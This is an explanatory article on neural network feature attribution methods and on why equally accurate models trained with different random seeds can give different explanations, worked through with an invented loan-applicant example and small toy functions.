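# Explaining neural network predictions and comparing feature attributions across training runs

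## Feature attributions, training runs and models that perform equally well

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input contributed to a trained model's output. A lender that turns down an application can use one to state which facts about the applicant counted most, and a doctor can use one to see why a program flagged a patient. However, the scores describe only one model. Training the same kind of network again on the same data produces a different model, often just as accurate, whose attribution may rank the inputs differently. Research on such differences between equally good models has grown quickly. In *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and found that 37.5% dealt with inconsistent explanations.

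### Networks and attributions

A trained neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers describing a case, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number, f(x). For a lender, the list might hold an applicant's income and debts, and the output might be an estimated probability of default. The network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, can number in the millions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on past cases with known outcomes. The weights no longer change after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

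Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an attribution as φ(f, x), a list of d scores. The scores depend on the model f as well as the input x, which is easy to forget when they are shown next to a person's name. Most methods also need a reference input x′ to represent the absence of the features, such as all zeros or the average case. The method then divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, and in many methods the scores add up to exactly that difference.

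An invented loan applicant earns $3,200 a month before tax and pays $1,600 a month on existing debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 50%. (The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, defines this ratio in *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* as monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income.) A lender's network, network A, predicts a 0.62 probability that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. The average applicant, who serves as the reference input, gets 0.20. The attribution method divides the 0.42 difference between them, giving 0.25 to her income, 0.12 to her debt-to-income ratio and 0.05 to her short credit history. If she asks for the main reason she was refused, the answer is low income.

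Those scores form a local attribution, which explains one prediction. A global attribution gives each feature a single value for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) takes the coefficient w_j as the natural global attribution of feature j and the product w_j·x_j as the local one. An applicant with no missed payments therefore gets a local score of zero for missed payments, even if the coefficient is large.

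A network has no single coefficient per feature, so analysts usually calculate a feature's global importance from its local scores, which measure its contribution to individual predictions. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these scores as Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory. With SHAP, analysts commonly average the absolute local scores over a sample and rank the features by the result, as *φ-Table* (2025) describes. They use absolute values because +0.3 for one applicant and −0.3 for another would otherwise cancel out.

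Averaging can still hide large effects on a few people. Suppose missed payments get a score of −0.01 for 95 applicants out of 100 and +0.40 for the other five. The mean absolute score is about 0.03, so missed payments rank below a feature with an absolute score of 0.05 for every applicant, even though they may fully explain the predictions for those five people. Two models can therefore have the same global ranking of features but different attributions for the same person.

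A ranking also carries less information than the scores behind it. Income ranks above the debt-to-income ratio whether their scores are 0.19 and 0.18 or 0.25 and 0.12, but in the first case a tiny change in the model would be enough to swap them. A ranking by size also drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

### What a random seed controls

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one model. Several of its steps use random numbers, which the computer takes from a generator. One starting number, the random seed, determines the generator's whole sequence.

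The seed determines the network's initial weights. It also determines the order in which the network processes the data, because training usually works through the cases in small shuffled batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Many procedures add dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on a few of them, and the seed determines those subsets too. Not every run has all three sources of variation. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) used a biological dataset small enough to process whole at every step, so only the initial weights and dropout varied.

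Researchers usually vary every source of randomness in training at once by changing a single seed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these sources. They trained 100 models that differed only in initial weights, 100 that differed only in batch order, 100 that differed only in dropout, and 100 in which all three varied. On tabular data, the kind a lender has, varying the initial weights changed the attributions most. On images, the sources differed much less in their effects, but the image experiments also used a different architecture, so the cause of the contrast is unclear. They recommend recording a separate seed for each source, since one generic seed may not be enough to reconstruct a run.

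Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same model twice, because a seed does not control randomness from the hardware and software, such as rounding errors and the way a chip splits up parallel calculations. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) distinguishes this from randomness in the algorithm. The hardware and software introduce only tiny differences, but training can amplify them. The paper cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantially different performance.

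Changing the architecture (the number, type and arrangement of the layers) is a bigger intervention because it alters which functions training can produce. Even a small change to the training data can lead to a different model. The statistician Leo Breiman reported that removing a random 2–3% of the cases could produce a quite different decision tree (a model built as a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error.

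Ganesh and colleagues sort a developer's choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Using dropout may be intentional, to make the model more robust, or conventional, because everyone does it. The choice of seed is fully arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. A lender might defend its choice of architecture or data to a rejected applicant, but it could hardly defend its choice of seed.

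In some experiments, the seed also determines which cases go into the training set, so runs with different seeds also differ in their training data. A reader comparing two studies has to check what the seed controls in each.

### Models that nobody has a reason to choose between

Suppose the lender trains its network again with a new seed and gets network B. Both networks classify 82% of held-out loans correctly, held-out cases being those kept back from training for testing. Both give the applicant 0.62 and the average applicant 0.20. The attributions differ:

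| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.12 | +0.27 |
| Credit history | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.42 | +0.42 |

Had the lender happened to deploy B, the main reason for the refusal would have been her debts relative to her income.

A and B are near-equivalent models. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) call two models approximately equivalent if, in a given context, nobody can justify using one instead of the other. Deciding how close their measured performance must be requires judgement. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) describe models with accuracies of 97.8989% and 97.8990% as clearly functionally indistinguishable, but say the threshold may depend on the context.

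The idea goes back to Breiman (2001), who named it the Rashomon effect after the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but give very different accounts of it. His main example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations will have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations he wrote out, only one variable appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. Breiman also found the effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on simple data, with new random initial weights each time. He got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, "each of which gave a different picture".

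Later work turned the effect into a set. If L(f) is the loss of model f on held-out data, L* the lowest loss of any model in a class F, and ε a tolerance, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

With classification error as the loss, a best accuracy of 82% and ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model with at least 81% accuracy. No one can enumerate this set for a neural network, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those that perform close to the best in the pool. Apicella and colleagues call the result an empirical Rashomon set, and it contains only models that the training procedure found.

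A retrained network does not necessarily belong to the set of models that perform equally well. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments 100 times each with different seeds and found that some runs, particularly in time series forecasting, performed far worse than the rest. A difference in attributions is much less interesting when it arises because one of the two networks trained badly, so researchers have to check performance before comparing attributions.

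When models differ only because of the seed, this is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance even when the data and the model specification stay the same. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions fit and the system gives no basis for choosing one.

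They were more concerned with deployment than with explanation. In medical imaging, language processing and other fields, they found that models differing only in such arbitrary choices could perform equally well on the ordinary test but differ on tests of some other behaviour. This disagreement between retrained models distinguishes underspecification from an ordinary flaw in the data. With a data flaw, a skin cancer classifier may learn to look for the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks predict cancer in the training images. Retraining would be expected to reproduce that kind of defect.

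Brunet and colleagues built sets of both kinds for three datasets on credit and insurance risk. They built each underspecification set by picking the best-performing combination of model class and settings and training it 100 times, varying only the seed, which controlled initial weights and batch order. They built each of what they call Rashomon effect sets by training 1,224 models, using 408 configurations of logistic regression and two kinds of neural network with three seeds each, and keeping the top 3%, or 36 models, which can therefore differ in class and settings as well as in seed. They found contradictory explanations in both kinds of set, where a feature counts against the applicant under one model and for her under another.

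This use of "Rashomon" is looser than the formal one, which normally covers a single model class. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extend the formal definition across classes, because developers usually search several and do not know in advance which is best. They found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between classes.

All of this can happen even when the models agree about everyone's outcome. Black and colleagues use the term "predictive multiplicity" when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions, and "procedural multiplicity" when they differ in how they arrive at a prediction. A and B show procedural multiplicity, at least for this applicant. Black and colleagues cite a starker example from Anders and co-workers, in which two credit models make identical predictions on every data point, but the explanation for one rests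 on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments.

### Whose reason is it?

Whether the applicant was refused for her income or for her debts depends on whether the ranking is meant to describe this model, the training procedure, or the world. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for measuring feature importance. Their measures are global and based on prediction error, but the distinction also applies to her case.

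If the ranking is about the model, the two rankings do not conflict. If the attribution method is faithful, meaning that its attributions correctly describe the model they were computed from, then income counted most in network A and the debt-to-income ratio counted most in network B. The lender used A, so income is a true answer, though it may be a limited one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can describe its model without error and still concern only one of many equally good models, and that another training run could have produced a different one.

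If the ranking is meant to describe the training procedure, establishing it requires training many networks and counting how often each feature comes first. Income might come first for this applicant in 55 runs out of 100, or in 98, and these are very different situations for a lender who has told her that income was the reason. Burk and colleagues call their version of this target learner importance. It usually involves refitting on resampled data, so it includes variation from the sample as well as from the random seed.

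The third reading, which people tend to adopt without noticing, is that low income is a better sign of coming default than heavy debts are. Burk and colleagues define this target through the best possible predictor, which for squared error is the average outcome among everyone with the same features. Nobody has that predictor, so analysts approximate it with the strongest models they can build. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) argues that in many scenarios this target is what analysts really want to learn about. But A and B fit the evidence equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes more generally that when many different models are equally good, a modeller cannot determine which of them generated the data.

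The applicant could not learn what to do from even the best possible predictor. Burk and colleagues warn that importance does not imply a causal effect, and Sarpong and Commey say that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference. Association and causal effect can differ greatly, as her two leading features, income and debt-to-income ratio, show. If she got a raise to $4,000 a month and kept the same debts, her ratio would fall from 50% to 40%. But an attribution lists income and the ratio separately, and some methods compute the scores by running the network on an applicant whose income has changed but whose ratio has not.

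## Attribution from gradients

The simplest way to score a feature is to change it very slightly, hold every other feature fixed, and measure how fast the output changes. That rate is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the list of all d rates is the gradient. Deep learning software already computes gradients efficiently because training depends on them. During training, the backpropagation algorithm works back from the loss through the layers to find how each weight should change. For an attribution, the weights stay fixed and backpropagation runs from the model's output back to the inputs.

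A function with two inputs can show how the main methods differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, with the input (2, 3) and the reference input (0, 0). The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the reference, which leaves a difference of 6 to divide between the two features.

### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The gradient of x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which is (3, 2) at the input. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 6 to 6.03, three times the change in x₁. The gradient ranks x₁ first because the output is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂ at this point.

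In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this idea to image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and its weights are the gradient at that image. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. Bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most. The maps were good enough to locate objects with an error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, although the network had learned only from image labels. The winner, which used full supervision, had an error of 29.9%.

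The size of a gradient depends on the feature's units, which makes it awkward for ranking features. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient for income becomes a thousand times larger while the predictions stay the same. Multiplying each partial derivative by the feature's value cancels the units, but it also changes what the score measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the change with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000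 came from the first.

For a linear model like this one, gradient times input divides the output exactly among the inputs. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), it gives (2 × 3, 3 × 2) = (6, 6), which adds up to 12 although the output is only 6. The method multiplies the slope at (2, 3) by the whole distance from zero, as if the slope were constant. But the slope for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 at the reference to 3 at the input.

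Multiplying by the input also treats zero as the reference value, whether or not zero means "absent". *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image format encodes black as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. The paper also warns that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

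### Flat stretches and noisy slopes

The gradient is sometimes zero for a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common components of neural networks. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. But x is the only input, so it must account for the difference between the output of 1 at x = 2 and the output of 0 at the reference x = 0.

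Suppose a credit model's predicted risk climbs with the debt-to-income ratio up to 45% and is flat above that. For an applicant with a ratio of 50%, the gradient is zero, so the ratio would get an attribution score of zero even if it was the reason the lender refused her. Removing features one at a time does not necessarily help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, where either one alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum. Setting one of them to zero doesn't change the output, so each looks irrelevant.

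Gradients can also be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues took one image and moved it a tiny distance in a random direction, so little that a person could not see the change and the classifier stayed correct throughout. The partial derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated strongly along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

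SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + gₖ), with each gₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that maps changed little beyond 50 samples. These results were judged by eye, since nobody knows the correct map for a real network. The paper also acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

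For x₁·x₂ the average converges to the plain gradient (3, 2), but with σ = 0.5 and 50 samples, each score is typically off by about 0.07. This error is estimator noise, which comes from the method's own random sampling while the model stays fixed. Anyone comparing two networks has to separate it from real differences between them. SmoothGrad also helps little where the function is flat. In the one-input example with σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score rises from 0 to about 0.02.

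The noisy copies can also contain impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black or an applicant's debt below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts their share as high as 12.6% in an image experiment.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat stretches by looking at the slope along the whole route from the reference input to the actual input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled:

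IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) passes through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at each point is (3α, 2α), which averages (1.5, 1) over the line. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole difference in output.

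A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. In the running example, 20 steps give 3.15 for each feature, a total 5% too high, and 300 steps give 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the scores' total with f(x) − f(x′) and increasing the number of steps if the two disagree.

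This check works because the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and the integral of each term is one feature's score.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with several axioms, including completeness. They used axioms because they could not find an experiment that could tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. If an attribution highlights something absurd, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be using it.

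Their sensitivity axiom has two parts. The first part says that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this on the flat stretch at x = 2. Completeness guarantees it, because the one changed feature must account for the entire difference in output. The second part requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

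Implementation invariance matters most for comparing training runs. It requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that several sets of weights may produce the same function, and that the initial weights can determine which set training reaches. A method without implementation invariance could therefore give different attributions for networks trained from two seeds, even if their outputs are identical on every input. Integrated gradients has this property because gradients depend only on the function. Networks that make the same yes-or-no decisions but compute different functions can still receive different attributions, since their gradients can differ.

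These axioms don't determine the path. Suppose the path in the running example first raises x₁ from 0 to 2 and then raises x₂ from 0 to 3. The output stays at 0 during the first part and rises to 6 during the second, so the scores are (0, 6). The opposite order gives (6, 0). Both results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues exclude them with a symmetry condition: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the features are equal to each other in the input and in the reference, they must get equal scores. Among methods that follow a single path, only the one that uses the straight line always meets this condition.

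That result is narrower than it sounds because averaging over several paths also satisfies the other axioms. This averaging leads to Shapley values, which can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley approach gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from several other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept that these derivations strengthen the case for the method, but note that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

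### The reference input changes the answer

None of the axioms determines the reference input. The analyst chooses it, and the choice can reverse a ranking. These are the integrated gradients of x₁·x₂ at the same input, (2, 3), for three references:

| Reference input | Output there | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

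Although the function and the input are the same in every row, the features tie in the first row, x₂ leads in the second, and x₁ leads by a wide margin in the third. A feature that has the same value in the input and the reference always scores zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and produces a near-zero output, such as a black image for object recognition. An image of pure noise could also meet these criteria, so they don't determine a single reference. For a loan application, a list of zeros is a poor choice because an income of zero is an extreme value, not a missing one. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that analysts ask what they want to measure differences against. A refused applicant might want to know how she differs from the average applicant or from the average accepted applicant, and the answers can differ.

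Analysts can also average attributions over many references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients in this way. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the references, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. Averaging the first two rows of the table gives (2.5, 3), with a total of 5.5. If the software draws the references at random, the sampling adds to the estimator noise.

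Comparing two networks' attributions is meaningful only if both use the same reference, and even then the attributions may add up to different totals. Networks A and B both gave the average applicant a 0.20 probability of default. If B had given 0.30, its scores for the refused applicant would have had to add up to 0.32 instead of 0.42, and every score could have been smaller without any change in the ranking.

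### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total, which they call relevance, to stay the same at every layer. In their basic rule, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each unit i that feeds it

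Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight on the connection. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, they get 4.5 and 1.5.

Bach and colleagues define the method by such constraints, so different rules with different results all count as relevance propagation. An auditor who reads that a developer used it therefore also needs to know which rule the developer used. One common version adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so it also gives zero on flat stretches.

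DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) passes back differences from a reference. It first runs the network on the reference input and records every unit's output. Then, for a unit that turns an input z into an output y, it replaces the slope with the ratio Δy/Δz, the change in output over the change in input. In the example with the flat stretch, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, whereas the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets the full score of 1.

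Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients. It broke down in recurrent networks that multiply units together, where its scores no longer add up to the difference in output. It also lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

p = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
q = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

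The networks p and q have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for p and (2, −1) for q, because its ratios depend on where in the network the subtraction of 1 happens. An analyst comparing p and q with DeepLIFT would therefore see different attributions even though the networks behave identically.

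### Grad-CAM

A heatmap of single pixels can be hard to read, and often the useful question is which region of an image counted. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works with an inner layer of a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages it over the Z cells:

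αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one filter responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "cat", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where their outputs are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell where their outputs are 0 and 5 gets −1. The last step turns this into 0, so the heatmap does not show evidence against the class.

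Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, whose grid was 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe. On one such network, boxes drawn around the highlighted region missed the object in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. These error rates measure how often the boxes disagree with people about where the object is, so a faithful map might do badly if the network relies on the background.

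Grad-CAM does not apply to x₁·x₂ or to the lender's network, because neither has spatial feature maps. To get finer detail in images, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation produces sharp images, but they noticed that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical.

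### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the saliency map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers cumulatively from output to input until no trained weights remained, and in a separate version randomised one layer at a time. At each stage it compared the new map with the original, mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It calculated the correlation for both the signed scores and their absolute values. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.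 Instead of randomising weights, a second test trained networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. For a skeletal X-ray, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages and for one with completely random weights. Such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model.

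Integrated gradients and gradient times input produced maps that, without signs, stayed highly correlated with the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so a black pixel scores zero and a bright one tends to score high even when the gradient is random.

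In one of several objections, Sundararajan and Taly replied that the sign is part of an integrated-gradients score, and that the method passes the test if the sign is kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports them. The rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero once the last layer was random, and all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. A credit applicant needs to know whether a fact counted for or against her, so the signed version is the relevant one for her.

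*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object. The experiments therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

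Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and questioned what a good score means. They compared the test with another measure of faithfulness, in which they blurred an image's 30 highest-scoring patches one at a time and recorded how far the network's score fell. Over 1,000 images, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

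Binder and colleagues offer two explanations. First, pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test because two noisy maps don't resemble each other, so the test favours methods with noisy maps. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers working, and these still respond strongly to some regions and not to others. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

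Blurring patches is also an imperfect way to evaluate attribution maps because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, it creates images unlike any in the training data. But their argument about noise does not depend on the blurring results. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

The original test is still used despite these objections. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each validate a new method by randomising the layers from the top down. The 2025 paper uses correlations without signs and takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a map of random noise would also have produced low similarity. As of 2026, passing the test still supports only the modest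 conclusion that Binder and colleagues drew. Failing it is more informative, provided the test kept the signs and the randomisation changed what the network computes.

The dispute affects comparisons between training runs. If a method mostly traces the edges in an image, its maps will agree closely across random seeds whether or not the networks use the same evidence. A very noisy method can make two similar networks look quite different. Stability across seeds is therefore a sign of faithfulness only if the method's maps also change when the network does.

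### Cost and access

Gradient methods take little compute because one backward pass gives the partial derivatives for all the features, however many there are.

| Method | Work for one explained prediction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients with respect to the inputs |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 gradient computations | The same |
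| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | The same, plus a reference input |
| Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | One backward pass with special rules (DeepLIFT also runs the reference input) | The weights and the output of every unit |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and a partial backward pass | A convolutional network and access to an inner layer |

The amount of computation multiplies when an analyst combines methods or compares many networks. Integrated gradients with 300 steps on 100 training runs takes 30,000 gradient computations per applicant, though this is still likely to be little computation compared with training the 100 networks.

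Access is often the harder constraint. Someone with a copy of the network can run any method in the table that suits its architecture, but an outside auditor may have only an interface that accepts an application and returns a probability. The auditor could estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, as when raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 gave a slope of 3. This takes at least one extra query per feature, and it fails if the interface rounds its output. If a lender's system rounds to two decimal places, a reported probability of 0.62 will usually stay the same after a tiny change in income. The auditor then has to make larger changes or remove features.

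## Attribution by removing features

A network needs a value for every input, so an analyst can't simply leave a feature out. Instead, they replace its value with something uninformative, such as the values of other applicants, and record how the output changes. This method uses neither the weights nor gradients, so it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

Suppose a second lender uses a simple rule in place of a network. It approves applicants with a long credit history if their debts are low, and applicants with a short history if they have a guarantor. Let H = 1 stand for a long history, D = 1 for low debts and G = 1 for a guarantor, with 0 for the opposite. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

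f(H, D, G) = D if H = 1, and G if H = 0.

All eight combinations are equally common, so the lender approves half of its applicants. One applicant has a long history, high debts and a guarantor, so her input is (1, 0, 1). The lender refuses her. The loan story is invented, but the function comes from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which uses it in a critique of Shapley values.

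### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion removes one part of the input and keeps the rest. For an image, an analyst covers a small patch with a grey square, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this across the image to make a heatmap. For the refused applicant, the analyst can replace one of her features with each applicant's value in turn and average the outputs. Replacing her debts raises the output from 0 to an average of 0.5, so high debts get a score of −0.5. Her guarantor gets 0, and her long history gets −0.5 because the guarantor would have secured approval if her history had been short.

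Those scores add up to −1, but her output is only 0.5 below the average. Occlusion counts the same 0.5 twice because changing either feature is enough to reverse the refusal. It undercounts when either of two features alone is enough to produce the output, as in the example from Shrikumar and colleagues where both features look irrelevant.

Permutation importance is a global measure. An analyst shuffles one feature's values across a held-out dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. If the true outcomes follow the lender's rule exactly, shuffling any one of the three features raises the error from 0 to 25%. The features are therefore equally important globally, even though the guarantor made no difference to this applicant's refusal.

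Permutation importance measures the change in error, so shuffling a feature can change many predictions and still give a score near zero if it raises the error on some examples as much as it lowers it on others. The shuffle is random, so analysts usually repeat it and average the results. Shuffling also separates values that belong together, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio.

### LIME's local linear fit

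LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, creates random variations of one case by changing many features at once. It runs the model on each variation and fits a linear function to the outputs near the original case. The coefficients of that function are the scores. For images and text, the variations usually remove whole regions or words, so each coefficient estimates the effect of removing one of them.

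Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write a version for numerical features as

β = the coefficients that minimise E[(β·x′ − f(x′))²] + λ‖β‖²,

where the average E runs over the variations x′, and the penalty λ discourages large coefficients. For the function x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), a fit with an intercept, no penalty and independent noise around the point gives (3, 2) on average, the same as the gradient.

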